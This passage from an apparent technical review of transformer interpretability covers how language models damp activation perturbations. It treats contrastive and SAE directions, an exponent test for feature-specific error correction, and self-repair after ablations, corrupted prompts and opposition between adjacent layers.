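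Lee and Heimersheim then tested individual SAE directions that were not active in the text. All of them changed the prediction more than isotropic directions did. Whether they also had more effect than mixtures of random vectors depended on the SAE. Directions from SAEs that use fewer directions to describe each activation had more effect, which might suggest that they are closer to the model's features. A simpler explanation, which Daniel Lee (2024) gives in a longer write-up, is that these directions may just be more aligned with the top principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

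Lee and Heimersheim also tested SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of only reconstructing its activations. These SAEs did not find more influential directions, though we might expect them to. Daniel Lee suspects that some of them keep predictions intact by placing their errors in directions that real activations rarely use, where the model is less sensitive. If so, an SAE can score well on predictions partly because the model damps its errors.

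### Contrastive directions

A *contrastive direction* is the difference between the average activations of two sets of prompts that differ in one respect. For gender, one set might contain "He ran home" and the other "She ran home". Subtracting the averages removes most of what the two sets share, and averaging over matched pairs reduces chance variation between sentences, leaving a direction associated with the chosen concept. Unlike an SAE, this method requires the experimenter to choose the concept in advance.

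In March 2026, researchers published a preliminary comparison of contrastive, SAE and random directions in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. They built contrastive directions from English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female, using thirty prompts for each side. For ten other prompts from the first side of each contrast, they rotated the last token's activation towards the second side. They perturbed layer 2 of Gemma and Llama and layer 7 of Qwen, and measured the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer. Their random directions were differences between activations from unrelated web texts, as in the corrected baseline of Lee and Heimersheim.

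The contrastive directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than the random ones, whereas SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones. This result held whether or not the activation's length was kept constant, and whether distance was measured by L2, KL divergence or cosine. It also held for perturbations at layer 8 instead of layer 2, although the plateaus were weaker there. In Qwen, the internal response corresponded to a visible change in the generated text. At a rotation of about 20 degrees, close to the angle at which the response peaked, about 80 per cent of generated tokens were Mandarin.

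The design favoured contrastive directions, because rotating an English activation towards Mandarin removes a property it has and adds one it lacks. The main SAE directions were those most active on the prompt, so moving along them strengthened something already present, which Lindsey's doubling results suggest is less disruptive. However, SAE directions active on the opposite side, such as Mandarin directions applied to English text, also had little effect, so the choice of already active directions does not fully explain the SAE directions' weak effect.

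### Comparing a direction with its mixtures

A contrastive direction might overcome the damping early only because it lies in a generally sensitive part of the activation space. Other directions in that part would then do so just as easily, and the concept's own direction would have no special status in the model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in June 2026 by comparing two candidate directions with combinations of the two. If each candidate is a feature, the model should be more sensitive to either one than to a blend. They use the term *feature-specific error correction* to mean that the model is less sensitive to perturbations along non-feature directions than along feature directions.

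The experiments started from 30 activations taken from five-token web texts unrelated to the tested concepts. The *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest rotation at which the median L2 response over these activations exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the largest response that both directions reached on their own. The angle therefore marks a point partway up the plateau boundary rather than the first measurable departure from the plateau.

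To form a mixture, they first made the two directions perpendicular to the activation and to each other. Call the resulting unit vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$. A mixture is then

$$d(\varphi) = \cos\varphi\; d_1 + \sin\varphi\; d_2$$

where $\varphi = 0$ gives the first direction, 90° gives the second and 45° gives an equal mixture. Every mixture has length one, so any difference in the breaking angle must come from the direction.

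They illustrate the method with contrastive directions for wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B. Given the opening "The other day I met someone who", the model described a man begging for bread after a 30° rotation towards poverty, a woman's earrings after a 20° rotation towards the feminine, and a homeless woman after a 30° rotation towards a mixture of the two. The mixture had a meaningful effect on the text, but breaking the plateau took a larger angle than the two separate directions would suggest if only the total size of the perturbation mattered.

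### The exponent p

To express this difference as a number, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model the response to a perturbation $v$ as

$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i\cdot v|^p\Big)$$

Here the $f_i$ are the directions to which the model may be especially sensitive, $w_i$ is its sensitivity along $f_i$, and $F$ is an increasing function. The higher the exponent $p$, the more one large component of a perturbation counts relative to several small ones with the same total length.

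Now let $f_1 = d_1$ and $f_2 = d_2$, and assume that the other directions contribute almost nothing. Rotating an activation $a$ by an angle $\alpha$ towards $d(\varphi)$ moves it by $\sin\alpha\,\|a\|\,d(\varphi)$ plus a change along $a$ itself. That second change is perpendicular to both directions, so it drops out, and the response becomes

$$R = F\big(\sin^p\alpha\;\|a\|^p\,[\,w_1\cos^p\varphi + w_2\sin^p\varphi\,]\big)$$

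The plateau breaks when the expression inside $F$ reaches some fixed level. If the first direction alone breaks it at angle $\alpha_1$, that level equals $w_1\|a\|^p\sin^p\alpha_1$, and the same reasoning applies to the second direction and $\alpha_2$. Dividing by the level removes the unknown sensitivities and leaves

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

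This is the equation of a superellipse, a curve that is a circle at $p = 2$ and approaches a square as $p$ grows. In the square limit, each direction has its own threshold, and a perturbation takes effect only when its component along at least one direction exceeds that direction's threshold.

For an equal mixture, $\cos\varphi = \sin\varphi = 1/\sqrt2$. If the two directions are equally sensitive, so that $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2$, the equation becomes

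$$2\left(\frac{\sin\alpha}{\sqrt2\,\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sin\alpha = 2^{1/2-1/p}\,\sin\alpha_1$$

At $p = 2$ the factor is exactly 1, so the mixture breaks the plateau at the same angle as either direction alone. Higher exponents require a larger rotation.

| Exponent p | Extra sine an equal mixture needs | Its breaking angle if each direction alone breaks at 20° |
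|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 20.0° |
| 2.3 | 5% | 21.0° |
| 3 | 12% | 22.6° |
| 3.4 | 15% | 23.2° |
| no limit (square) | 41% | 28.9° |

The fitted exponent for wealth and gender was 2.40, which corresponds to a factor of 1.06. The measured points were on average 1.2 per cent away from the fitted curve.

Because the function $F$ does not appear in the final equation, the exponent avoids some of the problems that affect plateau curves. For example, the squaring built into KL divergence applies to both the response and the threshold, so it does not change any breaking angle. The absence of $F$ also means that the exponent does not measure how flat the plateau is. A response proportional to $(|x|^{2.3}+|y|^{2.3})^{1/2.3}$, where $x$ and $y$ are the components along the two directions, would have an exponent of 2.3 and no plateau. The test measures differences between directions, so the L2 curves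 are still needed to show that the model damps small perturbations.

### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

With $p = 2$, the sum in the response model can be written with a single matrix:

$$\sum_i w_i\,(f_i\cdot v)^2 = v^{\top}A\,v, \qquad A = \sum_i w_i\,f_i f_i^{\top}$$

The matrix $A$ has one row and one column per dimension of the residual stream, so it has at most as many independent directions as the stream has dimensions, each with its own sensitivity. Adding more features can change the entries of $A$ but not its size.

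For example, suppose three equally weighted features lie in a plane at 0°, 60° and 120°. A perturbation of length 1 along the first has components of 1, ½ and −½ along the three features, and the squares of these components add up to 1.5. A perturbation of the same length at 30° has components of about 0.87, 0.87 and 0, whose squares also add up to 1.5. The total is the same in every direction, so the features' directions can't be identified from the response.

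The same happens in higher dimensions if the features are spread evenly over all directions. The model's average sensitivity to the features then equals its average over all directions, so the features cannot all be above average. If the features are concentrated in a few dimensions, the model can be more sensitive in those dimensions, but it will also be sensitive to mixtures of those features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that an exponent of 2 fails even without superposition. When the model is more sensitive to some features than others, mixtures of the features it is most sensitive to have more effect than the features it is least sensitive to have alone.

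A higher exponent can favour features over their mixtures, but does not always do so. In the three-feature plane, $p = 6$ gives a total of 1.03 along a feature and 0.84 halfway between two. At $p = 2.3$, the totals are 1.41 and 1.44, so the halfway direction is slightly more sensitive. Three features in two dimensions are much more crowded than nearly perpendicular ones in thousands of dimensions, but the example shows that the exponent needed to favour features depends on how tightly the model packs them.

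### Exponents for features and controls

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the exponent for six types of direction in Gemma-2-9B. They built 33 contrastive directions: 14 for concepts such as tense, sentiment and honesty, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages. Many of these overlap, especially the natural languages, and making two overlapping directions perpendicular changes what they represent. The researchers therefore kept only the 318 of the 528 pairs that had a cosine similarity below 0.1.

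The second type comes from MELBO ("mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors"), a method that searches for a direction with the largest effect on a later layer. It uses no labelled prompts, and the directions it finds often change a model's behaviour in an interpretable way. The third type consists of the 33 SAE directions that were most active over 10,000 web texts.

The other three types are controls. The first uses isotropic random directions. The second uses top principal components, to address Lee's concern that a direction may seem important only because activations vary a lot along it. The third and strictest averages 30 differences between randomly paired activations. It uses the same procedure as a contrastive direction except that the pairs have no concept in common.

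| Direction type | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra sine for an equal mixture, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

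The contrastive interval is well above the intervals for all three controls. The SAE interval is also above all three, but only just above the one for principal components. The intervals are fairly wide despite the hundreds of pairs, because each direction appears in many pairs and the researchers resampled directions to calculate them.

The MELBO result is weaker because its interval begins at 2.01 and overlaps with every control. The search itself may also raise the exponent, since MELBO looks for directions where the response peaks, and the response normally has to fall between two equally high peaks. An exponent above 2 would then show that the response has several separate peaks, which a quadratic form cannot have, but it would not be independent evidence that the peaks are features.

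A stronger direction doesn't always have a larger advantage over mixtures, as MELBO vectors also show. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) reports that MELBO vectors steer a model's behaviour more strongly than contrastive vectors, but the MELBO vectors have a lower mean exponent here.

The result for contrastive directions also appeared in five models from other families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen3, Yi-1.5 and Aya Expanse). In Gemma, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the perturbation to layers 5, 10 and 20, measured the response at earlier layers, and halved and doubled the threshold. They also replaced L2 distance with cosine distance or KL divergence, rotation with addition, and web text with English Wikipedia, Chinese Wikipedia or computer code. Across all these variations, the mean exponent for contrastive directions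 stayed between 2.24 and 2.63, and the median between 2.11 and 2.50. Matching controls in the other five models would show whether 2 is the right reference value there too.

### Rotating away from the candidates

If the exponent reflects how close a direction is to a feature, it should fall as the direction rotates away from that feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the direction from each of 40 contrastive pairs in steps towards a random direction, and repeated this with four sets of random targets. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

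The end point was predictable, since fully rotated directions are random and random directions had already given an exponent of about 2. The steady decline in the exponent is more informative, because it makes the result unlikely to depend on an accident of the exact contrastive directions. But the test does not show that the exponent peaks at these directions. A nearby direction might have a higher exponent, and rotating towards other candidate features could reveal it.

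In the toy denoising network from the previous section, where the true features are known, perturbations along pairs of those features gave exponents between 3 and 3.4. Two of the features broke the plateau at lengths of 4.1 and 4.3 individually, and an equal mixture of them broke it at 4.70. An exponent of 2 would have predicted about 4.2. As the researchers rotated the perturbations away from the true features, the exponent again fell towards 2.

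The exponent was highest in the network with the most features per neuron, as expected if more superposition requires more selective correction. However, the networks with more features per neuron also had sparser connections between features and neurons, with 15, 10 and 7.5 per cent of weights nonzero at 4, 8 and 16 features per neuron. Two features share fewer neurons when connections are sparse, which could also make the network respond to them more independently. Changing one factor at a time would separate their effects.

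### Why SAE directions give two different results

In the March experiments, SAE directions behaved much like random ones, but in June their exponent was higher than that of random ones. The two sets of experiments measured different things. The March experiments compared the angles at which SAE and random directions break the plateau. The exponent leaves out any difference between these angles, because calculating it involves dividing each direction's response by that direction's breaking angle.

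For example, suppose two contrastive directions each break the plateau at 20° and their equal mixture breaks it at 21.3°, while two SAE directions each break it at 40° and their equal mixture at 42.1°. The model is far less sensitive to the SAE directions, but the exponents are above 2 for both types (June means of 2.42 for contrastive and 2.28 for SAE), so even the SAE directions each have more effect alone than when mixed.

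The studies also used different directions. In March, the researchers mainly used the SAE directions most active on each test prompt, plus some chosen at random or for activity on the opposite class. In June, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used the directions most active across a large sample of web text, in only one model. These directions may approximate features better, or have more influence, than a typical direction from the dictionary.

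A tension remains if we extend the response model beyond pairs. For $k$ equally sensitive directions, the factor for an equal mixture becomes $k^{1/2-1/p}$. At $p = 2.28$, the sine of the rotation angle would need to be about a third larger for a mixture of 100 SAE directions than for a single one. A random direction resembles a mixture of many features, so SAE directions should leave the plateau noticeably sooner than random ones.

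The March baseline may explain why they did not. Its random directions were differences between real activations from unrelated texts, which usually differ in subject and style, and sometimes in language. Such a difference may contain parts of several highly sensitive directions that the SAE doesn't represent well. Measuring the breaking angle and exponent for the same SAE directions, against both isotropic and real-difference baselines, would test this explanation.

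### How much a small exponent can mean

The effect is modest for pairs, since at an exponent of 2.3 a mixture has to turn by about 21° where a single direction needs 20°. The difference from random directions also varies across texts. In the wealth and gender example, each feature direction produced a larger response than the isotropic baseline at every angle, but at some angles this held for only about 63 per cent of the 30 starting activations. Most of the variation in response strength therefore comes from something other than the feature-specific effect.

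The measured exponent may be too low, because contrastive directions only approximate features and imperfect alignment pulls the exponent towards 2. In the toy network, directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave exponents of 2.3 to 2.6 instead of 3 to 3.4. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that their language-model results could likewise come from true features with much higher exponents. However, we can't determine from the toy network how well the contrastive directions align with the language model's true features.

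The calculation also assumes that only two features contribute to the response. Each of the other features overlaps only slightly with the perturbation, but there may be many of them. Suppose Gemma-2-9B has 20,000 equally sensitive features pointing in random directions in its 3,584-dimensional residual stream. At an exponent of 2.3, their small overlaps together add about 1.8 to the sum, compared with 1 from the feature that the perturbation follows. This background is nearly the same for pure directions and mixtures, so it hides part of the difference between them. A true exponent of 2.3 would appear as about 2.1, and a measured exponent of 2.3 would imply a true exponent of about 2.6. These figures assume superposition, so they are not evidence for it.

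An exponent above 2 could also arise from an interaction between the two directions in a purely quadratic response. If the response to $x$ units of one and $y$ units of the other depends on $x^2 + y^2 + 2cxy$, a negative $c$ makes their equal mixture less effective. With $c = -0.1$, the mixture must be about 5 per cent larger than a perturbation along either direction alone to produce the same response, and the fitted exponent is about 2.4, even though no direction is privileged. Testing the opposite mixture, which adds one direction and subtracts the other, would reveal the interaction, because that mixture would need to be about 5 per cent smaller.

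The mixtures in the June study always contain positive amounts of both directions, so they do not rule this out. Random pairs should have positive and negative values of $c$ about equally often, which would give a typical exponent near 2, as the controls did. Contrastive pairs would need mostly negative values to produce the observed result. It isn't obvious why their values would be mostly negative, since the sign of a direction such as gender is arbitrary. Repeating the measurement with one direction of each pair reversed would settle this and also test the response model's assumption that opposite perturbations have equal effects.

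### Features, basins and other privileged directions

An exponent above 2 supports feature-specific processing more directly than it supports computation in superposition. Computation in superposition predicts that a model privileges more directions than it has dimensions, which is impossible with an exponent of 2. But the contrastive test covers only 33 directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions. A model with no superposition could give each of those directions its own neurons and thresholds, and it would also respond less to a mixture than to either direction alone. To show that superposition is involved, researchers would need to find high exponents for more directions than there are dimensions, or show that the exponent rises with the amount of superposition.

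It also does not identify the mechanism. Later layers might cancel a mixture's effect, or the mixture's components might both fall short of a threshold. Tracking the perturbation's component along each direction from layer to layer would help distinguish these cases.

Learned robustness, basins of attraction and a return to a curved surface could all still explain the plateaus. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that even if the plateaus are not error correction, the difference between candidate directions and controls indicates that the model treats the candidates preferentially.

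Basins can explain an exponent above 2 through the shape of their boundaries. A basin shaped like a ball around the activation would have the same breaking angle in every direction, giving an exponent of 2. If the basin instead had a flat wall facing each neighbouring concept, a perturbation straight at a wall would reach it soonest, and a diagonal one would travel further. Two perpendicular flat walls would give the square limit, and slightly rounded walls would give a lower exponent.

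Finlayson and colleagues found basins along several concept directions. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant answers lay in separate basins along the refusal direction. Moving a single token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. They also found that English occupied a much larger range of angles than Chinese or Greek.

This last finding suggests a way to compare the two accounts. If basins determine the breaking angle, the same language direction should break the plateau at different angles depending on where in a basin the activation starts. An activation near the English boundary should need less rotation than one deep inside. If each feature has a fixed threshold instead, the angle should depend on how strongly the relevant features are already present, but not on the distance to a boundary that other features help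 define. The two accounts overlap if feature thresholds form the basin boundaries.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to discover features automatically by searching for the directions that maximise the exponent. They report, without giving detailed results, that the search finds directions with high exponents that do not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary for a direction to be a feature, but not sufficient.

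A strong effect on behaviour is no better as a criterion for identifying a feature's direction. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024) started from a MELBO vector and found hundreds of perpendicular vectors that all made a model write code. They cannot all be the direction of a single "write code" feature. They might be separate features with similar effects, or different directions that lead into the same basin.

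Because the search failed, a high exponent is weaker evidence that a direction is a feature, although the controls show that high exponents are uncommon among randomly chosen directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest using the toy network to find out where the search goes wrong. Its true features are known, so an experimenter could maximise the exponent in that network and check whether the search finds those features or other directions with equally high exponents.

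## Repair after ablations, corrupted inputs and injected faults

A perturbation may have little effect because later layers do not respond to it, or because their outputs cancel it. Plateau curves rarely distinguish these cases. Researchers who study *self-repair* examine a related question using larger disturbances. They switch off part of a model, corrupt words in its prompt or flip a bit in its memory, and often find that much of its behaviour is unchanged.

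### A test for active correction

Let $\delta$ be a perturbation of the residual stream and $r$ the total change it causes in the outputs of all later layers. Because the stream is a sum, the final activation changes by $\delta + r$. The share of the perturbation that later layers cancel is

$$c = -\frac{\delta\cdot r}{\|\delta\|^2}$$

If the later layers do not react, $c$ is 0. At $c = 0.8$, they have removed four fifths of the perturbation along its original direction. A value above 1 means they overcorrect, and a negative value means they amplify the perturbation.

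Measuring $r$ requires two runs, one with the perturbation and one without. In a single ordinary run, a layer may write a vector that points against an earlier layer's output, but it might write the same vector whatever that output was. Because $c$ is a projection, it also does not detect a perturbation that has only changed direction.

### Self-repair after an ablation

An ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, its average output, or its output on another text. In 2022, Wang and colleagues ablated attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) that GPT-2 small uses to copy a name from earlier in a sentence. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, then did more of the copying.

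In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers and found that another layer compensated. Each ablation affected only a few later layers. Late MLP layers normally lower the probability of the most likely token, so they can compensate for an ablation by lowering it less. This compensation appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious explanation for learned backups.

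Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and general text. They define a head's *direct effect* as $\mathrm{DE} = w\cdot o$, where $o$ is the head's output and $w$ is the direction that raises the logit of the correct next token, with the final normalisation's scale held at its original value. Self-repair is the part of the logit's change that the direct effect does not predict:

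$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

With a fixed normalisation scale, this is the test above applied to one direction. The ablation changes the stream by $\delta$, so the direct effect changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the logit by $w\cdot(\delta + r)$. The difference, $w\cdot r$, is the later layers' contribution to restoring the logit. Those layers could restore the logit fully without restoring anything else the head wrote.

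Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of each head in Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text, across a million tokens of the model's training data. For many heads, the logit fell, but by less than the direct effect predicted, so the repair was incomplete on average. They give no overall percentage because dividing by small direct effects produces extreme values. Repair by later components also varied widely between tokens, from almost none to so much that replacing the head's output improved the prediction. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted how much the logit would change.

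Some of this repair needs no reaction from any layer. If $S$ and $S'$ are the final normalisation's scaling factors before and after the ablation, and no later layer reacts, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Removing a head whose output aligns with the rest of the residual stream makes the stream shorter, so normalisation enlarges what remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio of the normalisation scale before ablation to the scale after it, $S/S'$, is 1.02. Rescaling the original logit adds 0.30, and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91 per cent of the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects.

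Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect across many layers. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100 per cent and advise treating the figure as a rough indication. They also describe it as a share of the repair, but they calculated it as a share of the direct effect. If later components restored only 60 per cent of the direct effect, normalisation's 30 percentage points would be half of the repair.

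This mechanism does little to explain plateaus because it depends on the stream becoming shorter. A random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the stream and makes it slightly longer, and a rotation doesn't change its length at the point of intervention.

### Opposition that exists before the damage

Other self-repair occurs because ablating a head also stops later neurons from cancelling part of its effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 and the self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call the normal subtraction "erasure" and its disappearance "anti-erasure".

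A small number of neurons in the final MLP layer account for much of the repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least a tenth of the lost direct effect on more than 40 per cent of the tokens tested. The most helpful neuron varied between prompts. Picking the most helpful neuron on every token overstates the importance of a few neurons, because many others change slightly and partly cancel one another.

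An erasing neuron could also damp small perturbations. If it always subtracts 0.7 times what the head adds along a given direction, it cancels 70 per cent of any change in the head's output along that direction. But the response is still proportional to the perturbation, with a slope of 0.3 instead of 1, so it has no plateau.

Rushing and Nanda also consider a more switch-like explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, many components can perform the same task, and a later one performs it only if it still needs doing. They found a head in GPT-2 Medium that wrote less of its usual signal when they added its own output to its input, as if the task were already complete. However, the reduction was proportional to the amount they added, and some other heads reinforced their own output. They also observed that heads with basic roles, such as attending to the previous token,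 did not seem to be repaired.

Distinguishing a switch from a proportional response requires varying the size of the disturbance. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) did this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, using four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true, and each statement was paired with one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, carried 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict.

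They expressed each change to the core as a dose $\lambda$. A dose of 1 leaves a core neuron at its normal value, 0 moves it halfway to its value for the partner statement, and −1 moves it all the way. Ordinary ablations give noisy results partly because setting neurons to zero gives them different doses. The dose is −1 for a neuron whose normal value is 4 and whose value for the partner statement is 0, but −2 if those values are 6 and 2.

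At each dose, they measured how much other directions, mostly single neurons, contributed to the correct verdict. For a direction $r$ they fitted the line

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

where $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the contribution that does not depend on the core. A direction with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a *counterweight*, whose contribution to the correct verdict rises as the core's signal weakens. A backup that switched on only after serious damage would give a curve that stayed flat and then rose.

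Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of about 9 per cent of each direction's range. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit equally well. They selected directions connected with words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ among other directions. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked. In GPT-2 small's name-copying task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

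These results count as active correction, because the later directions change their output in a way that opposes the loss. They also cover disturbances smaller than an ablation, since a dose of ½ moves the core only a quarter of the way to its partner value. But the disturbance is along a direction the model relies on heavily, and a random perturbation would have only a small component along it. The response is also proportional, like that of the erasing neurons, so it cannot produce a plateau by itself. A limit on the response might help, and Ahmad and colleagues found that the compensation levelled off at doses beyond −1.

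### Opposition between adjacent layers

Later layers may also oppose earlier ones when nothing has gone wrong. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, recorded what each block added to the residual stream in ordinary runs on about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They then calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of blocks' contributions.

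In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, contributions from adjacent blocks pointed partly in opposite directions, mainly in the first two thirds of the model. Their cosine similarity averaged about −0.2 and reached −0.4 in some places. At −0.2, the second block removes a fifth of what the first added if the two contributions have equal length. Contributions from blocks further apart were mostly perpendicular or mildly aligned. GPT-2 and Phi models did not show this pattern.

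Chance does not explain similarities this low. Two random vectors in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions have an average similarity of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.016. Real contributions use fewer dimensions, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared adjacent blocks' contributions on different tokens. This kept each block's typical output but broke the link between the two blocks. The similarities then averaged about −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033, so even −0.1 would be about three standard deviations below average.

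The opposition was absent from OLMo-7B after 5 per cent of training, appeared at about 21 per cent and then strengthened. Janiak and colleagues found that plateaus also sharpened during OLMo-7B's training, but this doesn't show that either change caused the other.

A third influence might make both blocks write opposing vectors, so the researchers changed one block's contribution and measured how the next block's output changed. They multiplied the first block's contribution $a$ by $1+\alpha$ before the next block read it. As $\alpha$ rose from −1 to 1, the next block's output shifted almost linearly in the direction opposite $a$. When they removed $a$ completely ($\alpha = -1$), the next block sometimes wrote a vector in the same direction as $a$, partly replacing it. The next block therefore responds to the change itself rather than writing the same opposing vector every time.

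To find which parts of $a$ the next block opposes, Patrawala and colleagues calculated the eigenvectors of $(J+J^\top)/2$, where $J$ is the block's Jacobian. For a tiny perturbation along one of these eigenvectors, the block's response in that direction is the eigenvalue times the perturbation, so this one block's $c$ is minus the eigenvalue. Where the opposition was present, the eigenvalues for the 50 strongest components of $a$ clustered near −1 and near 0.5. The block therefore removed some components almost entirely and strengthened others by about half. Where the opposition was absent, the eigenvalues clustered near 0.

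An eigenvalue of −1 does not guarantee that the perturbation is gone, because averaging $J$ with its transpose hides any rotation. In two dimensions, for example, the matrix

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}-1 & -k\\ k & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

gives an eigenvalue of −1 in every direction. Adding its response to a perturbation of length 1 cancels the original and leaves a perpendicular one of length $k$.

About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, which suggests that the blocks counteract small changes in most directions. But how much they counteract a random perturbation on average depends on the mean of the eigenvalues, and a few large positive eigenvalues could outweigh many small negative ones.

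This may not be error correction. The first block's contribution was part of normal processing, and the next block may delete it because it is no longer useful. Patrawala and colleagues propose that one block adds several possible interpretations and the next removes those that do not fit the context. At "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one block might add hundreds, thousands and millions as possible interpretations, and the next might remove the wrong ones. They did not test this idea, but it fits their finding that opposition is more common on numbers, dates and punctuation than on words such as "sustainability". Opposition also becomes slightly more common later in a long text, where a token has more context.

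Another possible cause is that blocks receive no information about the length of the stream, so they may add too much to it and the next block then corrects the excess. But the pattern also appears in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalise each layer's output. Blocks that only corrected an excess would also shrink the whole contribution, whereas these blocks remove some components and strengthen others.

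Plateaus do not require adjacent opposition, since GPT-2 has them without it. GPT-2's counterweight heads show that correction could still be spread over many layers without neighbouring contributions pointing in opposite directions.

In models where later layers do oppose perturbations, a limit on how much they can cancel could produce part of a plateau. Patrawala and colleagues found that the opposition began to weaken once $\alpha$ passed about 2. Suppose later layers cancel 90 per cent of a perturbation, up to a maximum of 9 units. Perturbations of 5, 10, 15 and 20 units are then reduced to 0.5, 1, 6 and 11. The curve is nearly flat up to 10 units and then rises steadily. The curves between two prompts flatten again, but this one would do so only if the layers also started to pull the activation towards the second prompt's state. An experimenter could test this account by measuring $c$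 for random perturbations of increasing size and checking whether it falls at the plateau boundary.

### Corrupted words in the prompt

A model can also cope with corrupted input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained two small transformers without MLP layers, one with 4 layers and one with 10, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They trained the models on sequences without errors, then corrupted between 10 and 90 per cent of the numbers at test time. The 10-layer model still gave the right answer half the time with 40 per cent of the numbers corrupted.

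They also tested five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science, reading comprehension and commonsense questions. They deleted words, replaced them, scrambled their spelling or inserted irrelevant sentences, but left the answer choices and the answer itself unchanged. Deleting and replacing words did the most damage.

To locate the recovery, Garg and Beck ran the model on the corrupted prompt and restored the clean activations at selected tokens. In the 10-layer model, restoring a corrupted token at the first layer changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an uncorrupted token. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring uncorrupted tokens had the larger effect, and near the end almost all the effect came from restoring the final token, where the model makes its prediction. The pretrained models showed a similar shift, at depths that depended on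 the task.

Ordinary attention would produce much the same shift that Garg and Beck interpret as two phases of repair. Before the first attention layer, an uncorrupted token has the same activation in both runs, so restoring it changes nothing. Attention then carries the effects of the corruption to later tokens, and eventually to the final one. The experiment therefore shows where the two runs differ. Attributing the shift to repair would require showing that it is absent or weaker in cases where the model fails.

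The final token's activations provide better evidence. In the 10-layer model, when the model still answered correctly despite the corruption, the cosine similarity between the corrupted and clean runs at this token stayed near 0.95 throughout the model. When the answer was wrong, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. If later layers had undone a large disturbance at this token, the similarity should have dropped and then recovered. A steady 0.95 suggests that most of the disturbance never reached the final token. This is plausible for number sequences, because a few intact numbers can determine the rule. In the pretrained models, successful and failed runs were often equally close to the clean run.

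On average, switching off all eight attention heads in a single layer hardly reduced the 10-layer model's accuracy on corrupted sequences, so no single layer seems essential to the recovery. The model also recovers without MLP layers, whereas the plateaus in GPT-2 Large disappeared when Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the MLP outputs. Robustness to corrupted words may therefore have different causes from robustness to perturbed activations. A corrupted word is a large change that reaches the final token only through attention, while most plateau experiments perturb the final token's activation directly.

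One of Garg and Beck's tests does resemble a plateau experiment. They moved the final token's activation in steps from its clean value towards its corrupted value and compared the logit with a straight-line prediction based on the slope at the start. A quarter of the way, the prediction was accurate both for inputs the model answered correctly and for those it got wrong. At the full distance, it was much less accurate for the inputs the model got wrong. In the pretrained models, the prediction error for these inputs grew from about 2 times to about 4 times the error for correctly answered inputs.

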